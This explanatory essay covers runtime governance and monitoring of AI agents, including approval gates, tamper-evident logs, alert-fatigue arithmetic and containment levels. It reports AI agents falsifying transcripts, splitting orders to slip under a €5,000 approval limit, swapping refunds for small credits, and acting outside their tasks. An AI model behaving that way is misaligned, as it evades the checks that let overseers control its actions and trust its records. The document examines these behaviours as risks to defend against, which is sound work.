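Even the full set of tests would have missed the online shop's leaked address. Eticas lists "cross-customer contamination" as one way personal data can leak, but has no test for it yet. The shop's assistant could get a good grade for data leakage and then send one customer's address to another. To its credit, Eticas records the missing test as an empty slot. But it publishes these details for only a few worked examples, so outsiders can't see the empty slots for most risks.

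Test thresholds also require judgement. Eticas gives its worst severity rating to a model that reveals personal data from its context in at least 60% of trials, but sets the threshold at 30% for data memorised in training. The reason is that users know what they have typed into a conversation, while people in the training data may not know they are exposed. This is sensible, but it rests on people's expectations, and no benchmark could have produced either number. Galdon Clavell and colleagues call the limits a first calibration and add that in a regulated setting, a single leak may be serious whatever the rate.

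A general catalogue cannot set an acceptable leak rate for every system, because that depends on who would be harmed, how badly, and what the alternatives are. If one in a thousand conversations leaks private information, a shop with a million conversations a year should expect 1,000 leaks. A small clinic with 200 conversations a year should expect only one every five years, but that leak might reveal that a patient has HIV.

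Galdon Clavell and colleagues write that mapping the leakage risk once "discharges evidence" against seven frameworks "at the conceptual level". At that level, the mapping shows that the frameworks address roughly the same concern, but not that one test result would satisfy them all. The match with the AI Act, for example, is narrow.

Default limits are still useful, because a company that departs from them has to think about why. They would be more useful if each company recorded its own limit next to the test, along with who chose it and why. The files behind a tool like IBM's would be a good place for this record, since developers and governance teams could look up the same entry.

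## A purchasing agent's rules placed in its architecture

A company that has set a limit and recorded who chose it still has to decide which part of the system will apply it. Koch proposes a method for this and demonstrates it on a purchasing agent, which searches catalogues of approved suppliers, compares quotes, drafts purchase orders and asks people to approve them. Some of the agent's rules become automatic checks before each order. Others work better as limits on what the agent can reach, or as questions for a later audit. Koch has not tested the method, but experiments on customer-service agents suggest that automatic checks can prevent most violations of a written policy, if engineers first find the errors in the checks.

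### Five steps and seven parts

The method has five steps:

1. Take a governance objective from a standard or an internal policy.
2. Rewrite it as a control with seven parts.
3. Judge whether software can enforce the control while the agent runs.
4. Assign the control to one or more layers of the system.
5. Specify the evidence it will produce and who answers for it.

The table applies step 2 to two of the agent's requirements. The entries for approved suppliers come from Koch, but some of the entries for the approval rule are invented.

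| Part | Only approved suppliers may receive orders | Purchases above €5,000 need human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | The purchasing agent | The purchasing agent |
| Action | Create a purchase order | Create a purchase order |
| Resource | The supplier's record | The company's budget |
| Condition | The supplier is on the approved list | The amount is at most €5,000, or a person has approved the order |
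| Decision | Allow or deny | Allow, or escalate to a person |
| Evidence | A signed record of the decision | The approval, with the requester's identity and the time |
| Owner | Purchasing department | Finance department |

Filling in the table raises questions that a policy sentence leaves open. "Only approved suppliers may receive purchase orders" doesn't specify whether a failed check should cancel the order or send it to a person, or who keeps the supplier list up to date. Step 5 partly repeats step 2, because the table already includes the evidence and the owner.

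### Six questions about a rule

Step 3 decides most of the design. Koch's criteria amount to six questions:

- Would a review afterwards come too late?
- Can the software see all the facts it needs before the action?
- Can someone write the rule precisely?
- Does applying it take little social or ethical judgement?
- Is the action hard to undo?
- Will the log show clearly what the control did?

The more often the answer is yes, the better the rule suits a runtime check. Koch calls the criteria heuristic and gives them no weights, so they don't settle what to do when two of them conflict. A ban on suppliers that use forced labour would be urgent, for example, but the agent's software can't observe conditions in a supplier's factory. Koch sends ambiguous, high-impact decisions to a person by default. That helps here only if the person can find out more than the software can.

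A runtime check usually sits where the agent's software passes a request to a tool, because it can still stop the request there. Putting the rule in the agent's instructions is easier but weaker. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, point out that instructions make a violation less likely but cannot prevent one.

### Where the five requirements belong

| Requirement | Suits a runtime check? | In the design | While the agent runs | Afterwards |
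|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only approved suppliers receive orders | High | The agent sees only the approved directory | Compare the supplier's ID with the list | – |
| Purchases above €5,000 need human approval | High | – | Hold the order until a person approves it | – |
| The agent can access only the systems it needs | High to medium | Narrow credentials | Authorise particular tools and actions | – |
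| Supplier ranking is fair, explainable and open to challenge | Low | Design of the ranking | – | Regular audits, human review of exceptions |
| Every change is attributable and replayable | Medium to high | – | Record each action | Keep and replay the records |

"Approved suppliers only" becomes a check because the purchasing department has already done the difficult part by deciding which companies it trusts and listing them. Just before an order, the software only has to look up an ID on that list. Koch also restricts the directory that the agent can search, which makes the check easier to enforce. The check is still useful if the agent picks up a supplier's name from an email, or if the department removes a supplier after the agent has compared the quotes.

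No such list exists for fair rankings. If one supplier offers a printer for €900 with delivery in three weeks and another for €1,000 with delivery tomorrow, either could reasonably come first, depending on how urgently the company needs it. Unfairness may also show only across many rankings, for example if new suppliers almost always rank below old ones with similar offers. Checking one ranking at a time can't detect this, so Koch leaves fairness to the design of the ranking, regular audits and human review.

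Parts of the requirement can still become checks. Software can verify that the agent compared every quote that arrived before the deadline and saved a reason for its ranking. But a ranking could pass both checks and still be unfair, so the company shouldn't call them fairness checks. An auditor could calculate a measure like New York City's impact ratio for new and old suppliers.

Access belongs mainly in the design. An agent without credentials for the payroll system can't read salaries there, however cleverly an attacker words a message to it. Delegation complicates this, because an agent may act for a person and then pass work to another agent. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes that each agent should have only the permissions that everyone before it in the chain also has:

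effective permissions = employee's ∩ purchasing agent's ∩ second agent's

If an employee may order office supplies but not computers, and the purchasing agent may order both, the agent can order only office supplies for that employee. A second agent that may only read catalogues cannot order anything, even if the purchasing agent asks it to.

The record needs to include the agent, the tool, the inputs, the result, and the outcome of each check so that every change is attributable. Replaying a change is harder because a language model may not produce the same action twice, but an auditor can at least repeat the check. For this reason, Kaptein and colleagues want checks to be deterministic, so that the same inputs always give the same decision.

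The record also has to withstand tampering, a concern after OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their transcripts. In each of 2,000 trials, Tallam deleted one random entry from a log in which each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the previous one. The fingerprints exposed 88.2% of the deletions. The rest were at the end of the log, where no later entry held the missing one's fingerprint. Recording the latest fingerprint separately at intervals raised detection to 100%.

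### Three orders of €2,000

Comparing each order with the €5,000 limit isn't enough to enforce the approval rule, although that simple check makes the rule look like the easiest of the five. Suppose, in an invented extension of Koch's example, that the agent places three orders of €2,000 each with the same supplier in one week. All three pass because each is below the limit, although they add up to €6,000. The agent may do this without trying to deceive anyone, since splitting a large order is an obvious next step if the software refuses it with an error message that states the limit.

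The check therefore has to add up orders over a period. If *a* is the amount of the new order and *S* is the total of the orders to the same supplier in the past 30 days, the agent needs approval when

*S* + *a* > €5,000

For the three orders, *S* + *a* is €2,000, €4,000 and €6,000, so the third waits for human review. The reviewer should see all three orders, because the third looks harmless on its own.

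The formula contains several decisions that nobody made when writing the policy. Adding up purchases by supplier misses an agent that buys from three suppliers. Adding them up by department would catch that, but would also combine unrelated purchases. With calendar months instead of the past 30 days, the agent could spend €4,000 on 31 May and another €4,000 on 1 June without approval. But with the 30-day total, if the company buys €1,500 of canteen food from the same supplier every week, every order from the fourth onwards needs approval. The owner of the rule would probably want a separate limit for such regular purchases.

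The three orders may also belong to three separate tasks. Kaptein and colleagues distinguish the record of an agent's current task from a state that all agents share, and the total would have to be in the shared state. Suppose the total is €2,000 and two copies of the agent each propose an order of €2,000 at the same time. If both read the old total, both calculate €4,000 and pass, and the company has committed €6,000. The software has to check the total and reserve the amount in one step. It should also save the total it used so that an auditor can repeat the decision later.

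Cumulative checks already exist for payments. *APEX* (2026) describes software that calculates an agent's spending for the day before it allows another payment. In the experiments, the spending policy cut total spending by 27.3%, or $150. This shows that the policy reduces spending, but not that the blocked payments were bad ones. The daily total excludes requests that never led to a payment, so they don't use up the budget. A purchasing agent would have to count orders when it places them, because the supplier may not get its money until weeks later.

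Tallam discusses a similar trick, in which a customer-service agent replaces one large refund with several small credits. The proposed remedy is to require approval whenever the agent gives away money, whichever tool it uses, so switching from refunds to credits wouldn't avoid review. That removes the threshold, however, so people would have to approve even tiny amounts. Kaptein and colleagues warn that reviewers under time pressure may approve requests without properly checking them. To keep its threshold, a company also needs a running total of what the agent gives away.

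### Names for recurring designs

The approval gate is an architectural pattern, and its name lets a lawyer and an engineer refer to the same design. In *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) applied the software engineering practice of naming patterns to responsible AI. They reviewed 205 academic sources and 69 from companies, governments and other practitioners, and described the solutions that recurred. An earlier collection, *Responsible-AI-by-Design* (2022), covered only features of the product itself. According to *Developing Responsible Chatbots for Financial Services* (2023), the catalogue had grown to 63 patterns: 24 for governance, 17 for the development process and 22 for the product.

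Each entry describes the context, problem, solution, benefits, drawbacks, related patterns and known uses. An entry for the approval gate could list order splitting and overloaded reviewers as drawbacks, details that would not fit in a policy sentence. The catalogue also links governance patterns to the product patterns that support them. For example, one governance pattern is a software bill of materials, which lists a system's components, and the supporting product pattern is a registry that stores these lists. A governance team that asks for the list can look up what engineers would have to build.

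For *Documenting Deployment with Fabric*, Jorgensen, Brogle and colleagues (2025) interviewed practitioners about 20 AI systems in use and diagrammed each workflow with them. They expected three types of human oversight but found four recurring ones. One was conditional autonomy, in which the system acts alone in some cases and leaves the rest to a person, much as the purchasing agent does at €5,000. The interviews show that organisations use this design, but they don't show how often the people involved catch mistakes.

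A list of patterns doesn't explain how to combine them. *Agentic Design Patterns* (2026) criticises existing catalogues for offering either strategies too broad to implement or specific architectural choices without a common theory. Tallam's reference architecture is one attempt to combine patterns. One part, the reasoning plane, decides whether an action may go ahead. Four others carry out the decision: the network, the identity system, the machine the agent runs on and the data systems. For a purchase order, the identity system might issue a credential that expires within minutes, while the data systems give the agent access to only the relevant contract.

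This prevents four systems from each judging the order with only part of the information. Tallam acknowledges that an attacker who controls the reasoning plane controls every decision. The design also works best if the software can inspect an agent's plan before the agent acts, but few agent frameworks allow this.

Many purchasing policies also contain duties, which a simple "allow" or "deny" can't express. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) uses a formal language with permissions, prohibitions, duties and exemptions from duties. In its example, a payments agent may make a high-value payment only with approval from the treasury, and must then file a report unless the recipient is exempt. The purchasing agent could similarly be required to inform the budget holder after each large order. The software records the duty when it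 permits the action, but it can't guarantee that the agent will fulfil it, so someone has to follow up on missed deadlines.

Joshi and colleagues also put the approval threshold in the formal policy. They worry that companies will gradually give an agent more freedom until, in a phrase they quote, "no one made the decision at all". Schiff and colleagues would call this scattered responsibility. With the threshold in the policy, raising it from €5,000 to €10,000 leaves a record and can require a senior manager's consent.

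*Architecting Agentic Communities using Design Patterns* (Milosevic and Rabhi, 2026) combines a catalogue of 46 patterns with a formal model of obligations. Thirteen of the patterns are for groups of agents and people, and the model tracks an obligation when one participant delegates it to another.

But the vocabulary is not yet widely shared. Koch assigns controls to layers, Tallam divides enforcement among planes, and Milosevic and Rabhi sort patterns into tiers. A lawyer and an engineer who have read different papers could still misunderstand each other, and a company has little evidence for choosing one paper's terms over another's.

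### Architecture as a contract between teams

In 1968, Melvin Conway observed that organisations tend to build systems that mirror their communication structures. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply this to AI agents in *A Contract-Centered Architecture for Scalable and Manageable Agentic Runtimes*. An unclear handover between two departments can become an unclear dependency between two parts of the software. For example, the finance department might lower the approval threshold in its policy without telling the team that maintains the approval gate.

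Liu and colleagues suggest using the architecture as a contract between teams. For each part, the contract lists the owner, what the part guarantees, what it doesn't cover, how quickly it may change and what evidence other teams should receive. The purchasing agent examples in the table are invented.

| Part | Owner | Typical pace of change | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill: what the agent does for the business | Product owner and developers | Hours to weeks | How to compare quotes |
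| Harness: the software that admits and supervises its work | AI platform and governance teams | Days to months | Supplier check, approval gate |
| Scaffold: the infrastructure it runs on | Infrastructure, security and operations teams | Weeks to years | Separation from the payroll network |
| Data | Chief information officer and data stewards | Usually slower than skills | Definition of an approved supplier |

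The parts change at different speeds, which is a good reason to keep them separate. If a developer writes the €5,000 limit into the instructions for comparing quotes, anyone who improves those instructions can delete the limit by accident. If the limit is in the approval gate, it has a different owner and changes less often. One team may own several parts, so a start-up with ten developers wouldn't need four departments.

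This kind of contract can't replace communication, though. If finance and engineering rarely talk to each other, they may also forget to update it.

### What has been tested

Most of this work is still argument.

| Work | Tested so far | Not yet tested |
|---|---|---|
| Koch | Nothing | Whether the method puts controls in the right place |
| Kaptein and colleagues | Nothing | Whether a company can run such checks across all its agents |
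| Lu and colleagues | A review of 274 sources | Whether teams with the catalogue build better systems |
| Tallam | The core software, with simulated agents; average decision time of about 5 to 15 microseconds | Whether the whole architecture stops attacks on a real agent |
| Joshi and colleagues | A prototype that decides in under 10 milliseconds | Use in production, with real checks of credentials |
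| Liu and colleagues | Agreement with the expected result in 256 artificial cases | Whether companies can change an agent's skills and its infrastructure independently |

Speed is therefore unlikely to be the obstacle. A company would want to know whether the checks prevent violations and whether the agent can still do its job.

In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) compared agents that had a written policy only in their instructions with agents that also had software checking their tool calls. The software uses a language model to turn the policy into rules, then looks for errors in the rules. It applies them before each tool call without using a language model. The tests simulated customer service for an airline and a shop.

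| | Without checks | With checks |
|---|---|---|
| Airline: changes that broke the policy | 66.3% (234 of 353) | 2.6% (3 of 116) |
| Shop: changes that broke the policy | 30.8% (188 of 611) | 6.9% (40 of 582) |
| Airline: tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| Shop: tasks completed | 52.4% | 50.2% |

Neither difference in completed tasks is statistically significant, but the airline agent became more consistent. Its estimated chance of completing the same task in all three attempts rose from 23% to 37%, a statistically significant increase. It also made a third as many changes, so the checks worked partly by stopping it from acting.

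An agent can succeed more often with fewer options because it may be unable to undo a wrong cancellation, but it can try something else after a refusal. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports the same effect. According to Yu and colleagues, four hand-written checks raised GPT-4o mini's success on airline tasks from 29.6% to 42.0%.

Yu and colleagues mainly used a fairly small model, and a stronger one might break fewer rules to begin with. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on the same benchmark. Where the agents broke the policy, enforcement improved compliance without reducing task success. All these experiments used simulated customers, and none involved a purchasing agent.

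Among the candidate rules that the language model extracted, 37% of those for the airline and 13% of those for the shop had structural defects. One shop rule required the agent to identify the customer before using any tool, including the tools for identifying customers. Software can find this kind of error by comparing the rule with the list of tools.

The same kind of software check can't find a rule that runs without errors but means the opposite of the policy. A telecoms policy told agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, and the language model turned this into a rule against requesting payment for overdue bills. Yu and colleagues found the mistake by replaying recorded conversations. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in conversations where the agent had completed its task. A company could likewise test an approval gate on last year's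 purchase orders before switching it on.

### Precise rules and broad norms

The most serious objection is that a precise rule narrows the norm it came from. The company wants honest and reliable suppliers, but the check only tests whether an ID is on a list. If a fraudster buys an approved supplier, its ID stays on the list and the agent keeps ordering from it. The check may even make matters worse if employees stop reviewing suppliers because the software approves them. Koch uses the term policy fidelity for whether a control keeps the meaning of the original objective or turns it into a "misleading heuristic".

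The airline policy requires the customer's confirmation before a change, and the violation rate depends on how that rule is read. If each change needs its own "yes", 66.3% of the unchecked agent's changes broke the policy, compared with 36.8% if one "yes" covers everything the agent has announced. The policy also requires the agent to list the details before asking for confirmation, but the reference rules used for scoring left this out because software couldn't check it.

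Narrowing can also distort the measurement. An audit showed that the reference rules for the shop had missed two kinds of violation, including refunds to the wrong card. When Yu and colleagues added these to the rules, the measured violation rate with the checks rose from 3.3% to 6.9%, although the agent's behaviour was the same.

A rule can also be too broad. In a simulated bank, Yu and colleagues allowed payments only to recipients whom the user had named or paid before. When a user asked the agent to pay a bill saved in a file, the check blocked the payment because the account number appeared only in the file. This protects the user from forged bills but also blocks real ones. In the worst of their test environments, the checks reduced success on legitimate tasks by 76 percentage points. A purchasing agent with the same rule would have trouble with every new supplier's first invoice.

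Graded scores might preserve some of the nuance. Kaptein and colleagues let each check return a probability of a violation and combine the results as

*v* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…

Two checks with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2 give a combined score of 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28. The formula is valid only if the checks are independent, and a company may have no data to support either number. Kaptein and colleagues list calibration as an open problem. For fair ranking, a score of 0.28 would look more exact than a yes or no, but it would involve the same unsettled judgement.

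The objection holds for fairness, but it is weaker for rules like the one on approved suppliers. Without a narrow check, an agent will seldom follow the whole norm anyway. The airline agent had the full policy in its instructions and still broke it in most of its changes, at least on the stricter reading. A narrow rule that reliably stops orders to unknown companies is worth having, as long as nobody mistakes it for the whole norm.

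Yu and colleagues store the original policy sentence with each rule, which makes the two easier to compare. None of Koch's seven parts records what a control leaves out, but a company could add an eighth that does. For the supplier check, it might read, "Does not detect changes of ownership; purchasing reviews these every January."

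## Runtime indicators and who acts on them

The check on approved suppliers doesn't detect whether a fraudster has bought one of them, and a review every January could miss the sale for almost a year. A company could find out sooner by watching for orders to suppliers that have recently changed their bank account. But this protects the company only if someone receives the alert, believes it and has permission to stop the order. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026), a NIST report that draws on three workshops and 87 papers, found broad agreement that AI systems need monitoring after release, but few established methods for doing it. It lists "Who monitors?" among the open questions.

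### Five decisions behind an indicator

To turn a risk into an indicator, a company has to choose an event that software can observe, a way to measure it, a threshold, a person to alert, and what that person may stop. The table shows these choices for an ordinary software fault and for the supplier with a new owner. The event, measure and threshold in the first column come from a Microsoft monitor described in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025). The other entries are invented.

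| Decision | Ordinary software alert | Signal about what the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A call to another service fails | The agent orders from a supplier that changed its bank account in the past 30 days |
| Measure | Share of calls that fail within 60 minutes | Number of such orders |
| Threshold | More than 4% | One |
| Person alerted | Engineer on call for the service | Purchasing officer on duty |
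| What that person may stop | Traffic to the service | Payments to that supplier |

The Microsoft alert is easy to act on because it came with a list of errors, including expired login keys, and a link to a troubleshooting guide.

The supplier alert is harder because nothing has failed, and most suppliers that change banks are honest. The purchasing officer has to phone someone to find out whether anything is wrong.

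To raise such alerts, a company needs records of what its agents do. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), a monitoring framework developed at the bank Barclays, sorts these records into three kinds: the agent's internal steps (such as setting a goal), its actions, and its contacts with people and other agents. Rules can then cover whole sequences of events. In one example, the software reports a violation if a manager does not approve a bank transfer within 60 seconds. A count of errors would not reveal the missing approval. However, some agent software reports mainly actions, so a company can't monitor the goals and plans behind them.

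### Nineteen real alerts out of 519

Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, and 20 of them break a rule. A monitor catches 95% of the violations and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless actions:

- real alerts: 0.95 × 20 = 19
- false alerts: 0.005 × 99,980 ≈ 500
- share of alerts that are real: 19 ÷ 519 ≈ 3.7%

A governance team may well accept this monitor because it would look good in a test report: it misses only one violation a day and raises no alert on 99.5% of harmless actions. But the engineer on call has to check an average of 27 alerts to find one real violation. If the alerts arrive in random order, the first 20 will all be false on nearly half of days. At five minutes each, checking all 519 of the day's alerts takes 43 hours, which is more than five people can do in a working day. If the engineer starts to ignore the alerts, which would be understandable, the monitor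 no longer protects anyone.

Both groups have read the figures correctly. The governance team divides the number of false alerts by the number of harmless actions, while the engineer divides it by the total number of alerts. "False positive rate" usually means the first calculation, which gives 0.5% here, but Wang and colleagues use the term for the second, which gives 96%. A policy that limits the false positive rate to 1% would therefore allow this monitor under the usual definition but forbid it under Wang and colleagues' definition.

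Few of the alerts are real mainly because violations are rare. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research, credits Axelsson with formalising this problem for computer security more than two decades ago. Catching every violation would barely help, because only 20 of 520 alerts, or 3.8%, would be real. For half of the alerts to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one harmless action in 5,300, instead of one in 200.

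A second check can reduce the load. If it keeps 90% of the real alerts and 10% of the false ones, and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, the engineer gets about 67 alerts a day, of which 17 are real. But the company then misses about three violations a day instead of one. The governance team knows better how serious a missed violation is, and the engineers know how many alerts they can check, so they should decide together whether to add the second check.

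### More alerts than people can check

Security teams have long had this problem. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) cites measurements from a security centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% corresponded to true attacks, or roughly 2 to 13 a day. Another 49% correctly matched a rule but had a legitimate business explanation. A more accurate detector would not remove those alerts, because they were already correct matches.

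People sometimes stop using the alerts. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (2025) describes reviewers who received thousands of alerts a day about health data. They went back to inspecting the data by hand and missed important events, especially in smaller regions. When there were few alerts, they couldn't tell whether public health was stable or the system was badly adjusted.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated how tiredness might affect the people who review an agent's actions. The reviewer judges the first 25 actions perfectly, then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. When the monitor sent all 125 test actions to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent only 64% of the actions, even though some dangerous ones then went unreviewed.

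The result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire this way, and the test actions were deliberately difficult, so the percentages don't predict what would happen in a company. But the simulation shows that a rule to send every doubtful action to a person can backfire. Turan also had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The pragmatic one considered 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the cautious one only 45. If real colleagues disagree this much, someone has to decide what counts as a violation before anyone can calculate a false-alarm rate.

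Engineers can also improve the rules. *AlertGuardian* (2026) reports on software that proposed more than 300 changes to the alert rules of a large online gaming platform. Engineers adopted nearly 100 of them, and the refined rules removed over 50,000 false alerts a day. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) describes a security centre with about 290,000 rules, where analysts treat about 9,000 as background information, some because they are so often wrong. These rules can still support an investigation that started with a better alert.

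### Which agents to watch most closely

A company can also reserve the closest monitoring for its most capable agents. Wang and colleagues propose an agency-risk index with three dimensions: autonomy, adaptability, and continuity, which is how much the agent remembers between sessions. Each dimension has four criteria, and each criterion gets 0 to 3 points. The index is the average of the three dimensions, each as a share of its 12 possible points. Here it is for the purchasing agent, with invented scores:

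- autonomy: 2 for planning, 0 for changing its goals, 1 for using tools, 2 for deciding alone = 5
- adaptability: 1 for reacting to changed circumstances, 0 for the rest = 1
- continuity: 2 for memory, 1 for each of the rest = 5

index = ⅓ × (5/12 + 1/12 + 5/12) ≈ 0.31

This puts the agent in the second of four tiers, which runs from 0.25 to 0.50. Agents in higher tiers get more frequent monitoring and stricter responses to the same violation.

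The index is easy to calculate and gives lawyers and engineers the same 12 criteria to discuss. But if the company raised the approval limit from €5,000 to €500,000, the score would stay the same, because the agent would still decide alone within set limits. Wang and colleagues cover the money at stake in a separate table. The index mostly describes what an agent can do, so a company needs other measures to detect changes in the agent's behavior.

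For this, their framework compares an agent's recent behaviour with its usual behaviour when it pursues the same goal. In one example, a compliance agent begins to send fewer alerts although its goal hasn't changed, and the software reports the difference. de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, propose a similar indicator for whole groups of agents:

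*M*₂ = 1 − *D* / ln 2

*D* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. *M*₂ is 1 if the agents behave exactly as expected and 0 if the observed and expected behaviour have nothing in common. For example, if two suppliers normally get half of the orders each and one starts getting 90%, *M*₂ falls to about 0.85.

An indicator like this suits the requirement for fair supplier rankings. But a score of 0.85 isn't enough to tell why the orders shifted. The other supplier may have run out of stock. The score would also be the same if the shift had favoured the other supplier, so whoever gets the alert needs to see the orders as well as the score. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues, who work at the AI lab of the bank Santander, tested the idea only in simulations. In one case they constructed, the indicator raised an alarm earlier than a monitor that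 waited for a prohibited outcome.

Wang and colleagues tested their framework on 1,033 invented scenarios. It detected 99.81% of violations, compared with 93.98% and 68.52% for two combinations of existing tools, and almost none of its detections were false. It stopped only 58% of the attempted violations before they were complete. Language models wrote the scenarios, produced the logs and calculated the results. About a third of the scenarios were harmless, whereas 99.98% of actions in the example above are. The test is therefore weak evidence of how many false alerts a bank's staff would get.

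### Three kinds of engineering team

Iyer examined whether engineering teams are organised to respond to such signals. The study compares three model teams, which differ in seven ways:

| | Pure software engineering | Hybrid | AI-native |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Same input, same output | Varies in the AI components | Mostly varies |
| Actions | People trigger them | AI recommends, people approve anything irreversible | Agents act over several steps |
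| Tests | Cover the code | Also sample the AI's behaviour | Attack the system and check it while it runs |
| Owner of an incident | The team that built the feature | Several teams | Unclear |
| Alerts | Errors and delays | Also declining quality | What the agent did |
| Data | Known in advance | Also goes to outside models | The agent chooses during the task |
| Changes | Separate releases | Also model updates | Continuous, sometimes unannounced |

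Iyer describes each team's arrangement for handling risk in five parts: who is responsible for each part of the system (ownership), which checks the team runs (tests), which conditions raise an alert (triggers), who may contain a failure and how (authority), and which events the team can observe (monitoring).

The study then gives the teams 20 scenarios. Fifteen are divided equally among security, privacy, autonomy, change and ownership. In one, an agent takes an irreversible action outside its task; in another, an alert reaches nobody with the authority to undo a change. The remaining five scenarios are about the boundary between two teams.

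Each team gets 0 to 2 points for detecting the failure, 0 to 2 for containing it and 0 to 2 for escalating it to someone responsible. Detection depends on triggers and monitoring, containment on authority, and escalation on ownership. A total of 0 to 2 counts as low coverage, 3 or 4 as medium, and 5 or 6 as high. These are the results without the boundary scenarios:

| Team | Scenarios it can face | Low | Medium | High | Median total |
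|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure software engineering | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Hybrid | 9 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| AI-native | 15 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 3 |

In four of the five low results, the team got no points for escalation because nobody owned the problem. When Iyer assigned owners to the AI-native team's tool specifications, chains of actions and boundary with other teams, all five low results disappeared without any new alerts.

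The medians compare different sets of scenarios, since a team without agents can't suffer an agent's mistake. Iyer acknowledges that excluding such scenarios affects the outcome. If every team faced every scenario, the pure software team would have the most low results. The exclusion seems reasonable, but the table doesn't show that AI-native teams are worse at the same job.

### An estimate that arrives as a fact

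Iyer's main finding is that the worst uncovered failures arise where one team's uncertain output enters another team's system as fact. To extend the purchasing example, suppose one team's model scores how likely each invoice is to be genuine, and another team's accounting system pays every invoice that scores above 0.7.

If the scores of forged invoices are normally distributed around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the system pays 2.3% of them. After the first team updates its model, the average is still 0.5, but the standard deviation is 0.2 and the system pays 15.9%. The scores keep the same format and stay within the limits the first team promised, so neither team gets an alert. The accounting team may spend weeks looking for a fault in its own software.

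Iyer scores this kind of failure 0 for detection, 0 for escalation and 1 for containment. It gets the 1 because the first team can restore the old model once someone finds the cause, though this won't recover the money the company has already paid. If the second team's system is designed to handle uncertainty, for example by sending scores near the threshold to a person, the total rises from 1 to 3. Across the five boundary scenarios, such a system raises typical coverage from low to high.

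Iyer's real example is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that used people's average income to calculate whether they had been overpaid benefits. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second has an average income of A$1,000 a fortnight. If an automated system treats that average as actual income, the person appears to have been earning money while claiming benefits. The scheme raised about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts against roughly 433,000 people. It used simple arithmetic rather than a trained model, but the mistake at the boundary was the same.

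All these scores come from Iyer's model, not from real teams. They depend on the premise that AI-native teams lack owners for their tool specifications, chains of actions and boundaries. When Iyer changed other parts of the model at random, the two main findings usually held. Three experienced engineering managers recognised most of the scenarios from practice. Two of them wanted systems that can handle uncertain input but said they "do not see it happening". Their responses make the premise plausible, but nobody has established how common such teams are.

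### Who may stop the agent

Iyer recommends naming an owner, a trigger and an authority for each weak area. For a chain of actions, the workflow's owner would get an alert when the agent acts outside its task, and could stop that run. At the boundary between two systems, the two teams would name a joint owner with the authority to correct both. An alert is of little use without such authority or a clear rule for using it, as OpenAI's alert before the July 2026 break-in showed.

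People may hesitate to use a switch that can only turn everything off. A trading agent that stops halfway through a transaction may leave a bank exposed to losses. Wang and colleagues therefore propose four levels of containment:

1. The agent continues, but people watch more closely and approve risky decisions.
2. It finishes its current task but can't make new plans.
3. It loses some of its tools, or can only read data.
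4. It moves to an isolated environment, where its actions have no real effect.

In their example for an investment bank, a trading agent is monitored more closely if it deviates from its strategy by more than two standard deviations, restricted if it accesses an unauthorised type of investment, and isolated if its position exceeds 150% of the limit. The first threshold may be too sensitive. If the deviations are normally distributed, 4.6% of measurements exceed it by chance, so one independent measurement a minute would cause about 22 false alerts in an eight-hour day.

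Many companies don't know how quickly they could stop an AI system. ISACA (2026), a professional association, polled more than 3,400 people in IT auditing, security and related jobs. Of these, 56% did not know how long it would take to halt an AI system after a security incident, 32% thought they could do it within an hour, and 20% did not know who would be responsible if the system caused harm. Some respondents may not know because their job doesn't involve stopping AI systems, but only 12% reported that their organisation has a documented shutdown process and tests it regularly.

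The best field data on response times come from Microsoft. Chen and colleagues compared incidents in its generative AI services with incidents in its other cloud services between June 2020 and February 2024:

| | Generative AI services | Other services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people reported, not monitors | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among incidents from monitors | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Average time to mitigate, in undisclosed units | 1.12 | 0.65 |

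Generative AI incidents therefore took 72% longer to bring under control. Nearly half of the generative AI services were still in development or preview, so some of the difference may have disappeared as they matured. Incidents that monitors detected took less time than those that people reported, partly because the alerts often included instructions. Most of the serious incidents that Chen and colleagues analysed in depth were slow services or failed deployments, which are easier to recognise than a bad decision by an agent.

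### When teams manage the number

Critics of indicators object that teams will improve the number instead of the system. Suppose the engineer with 519 alerts silences those about computer equipment, which produce 300 of the false alerts and 4 of the real ones. That leaves 215 alerts, of which 15 are real. The share of real alerts rises from 3.7% to 7.0%, and the engineer has less work. A manager who sees only the alerts will think the monitor has improved, but it now catches 75% of violations instead of 95%.

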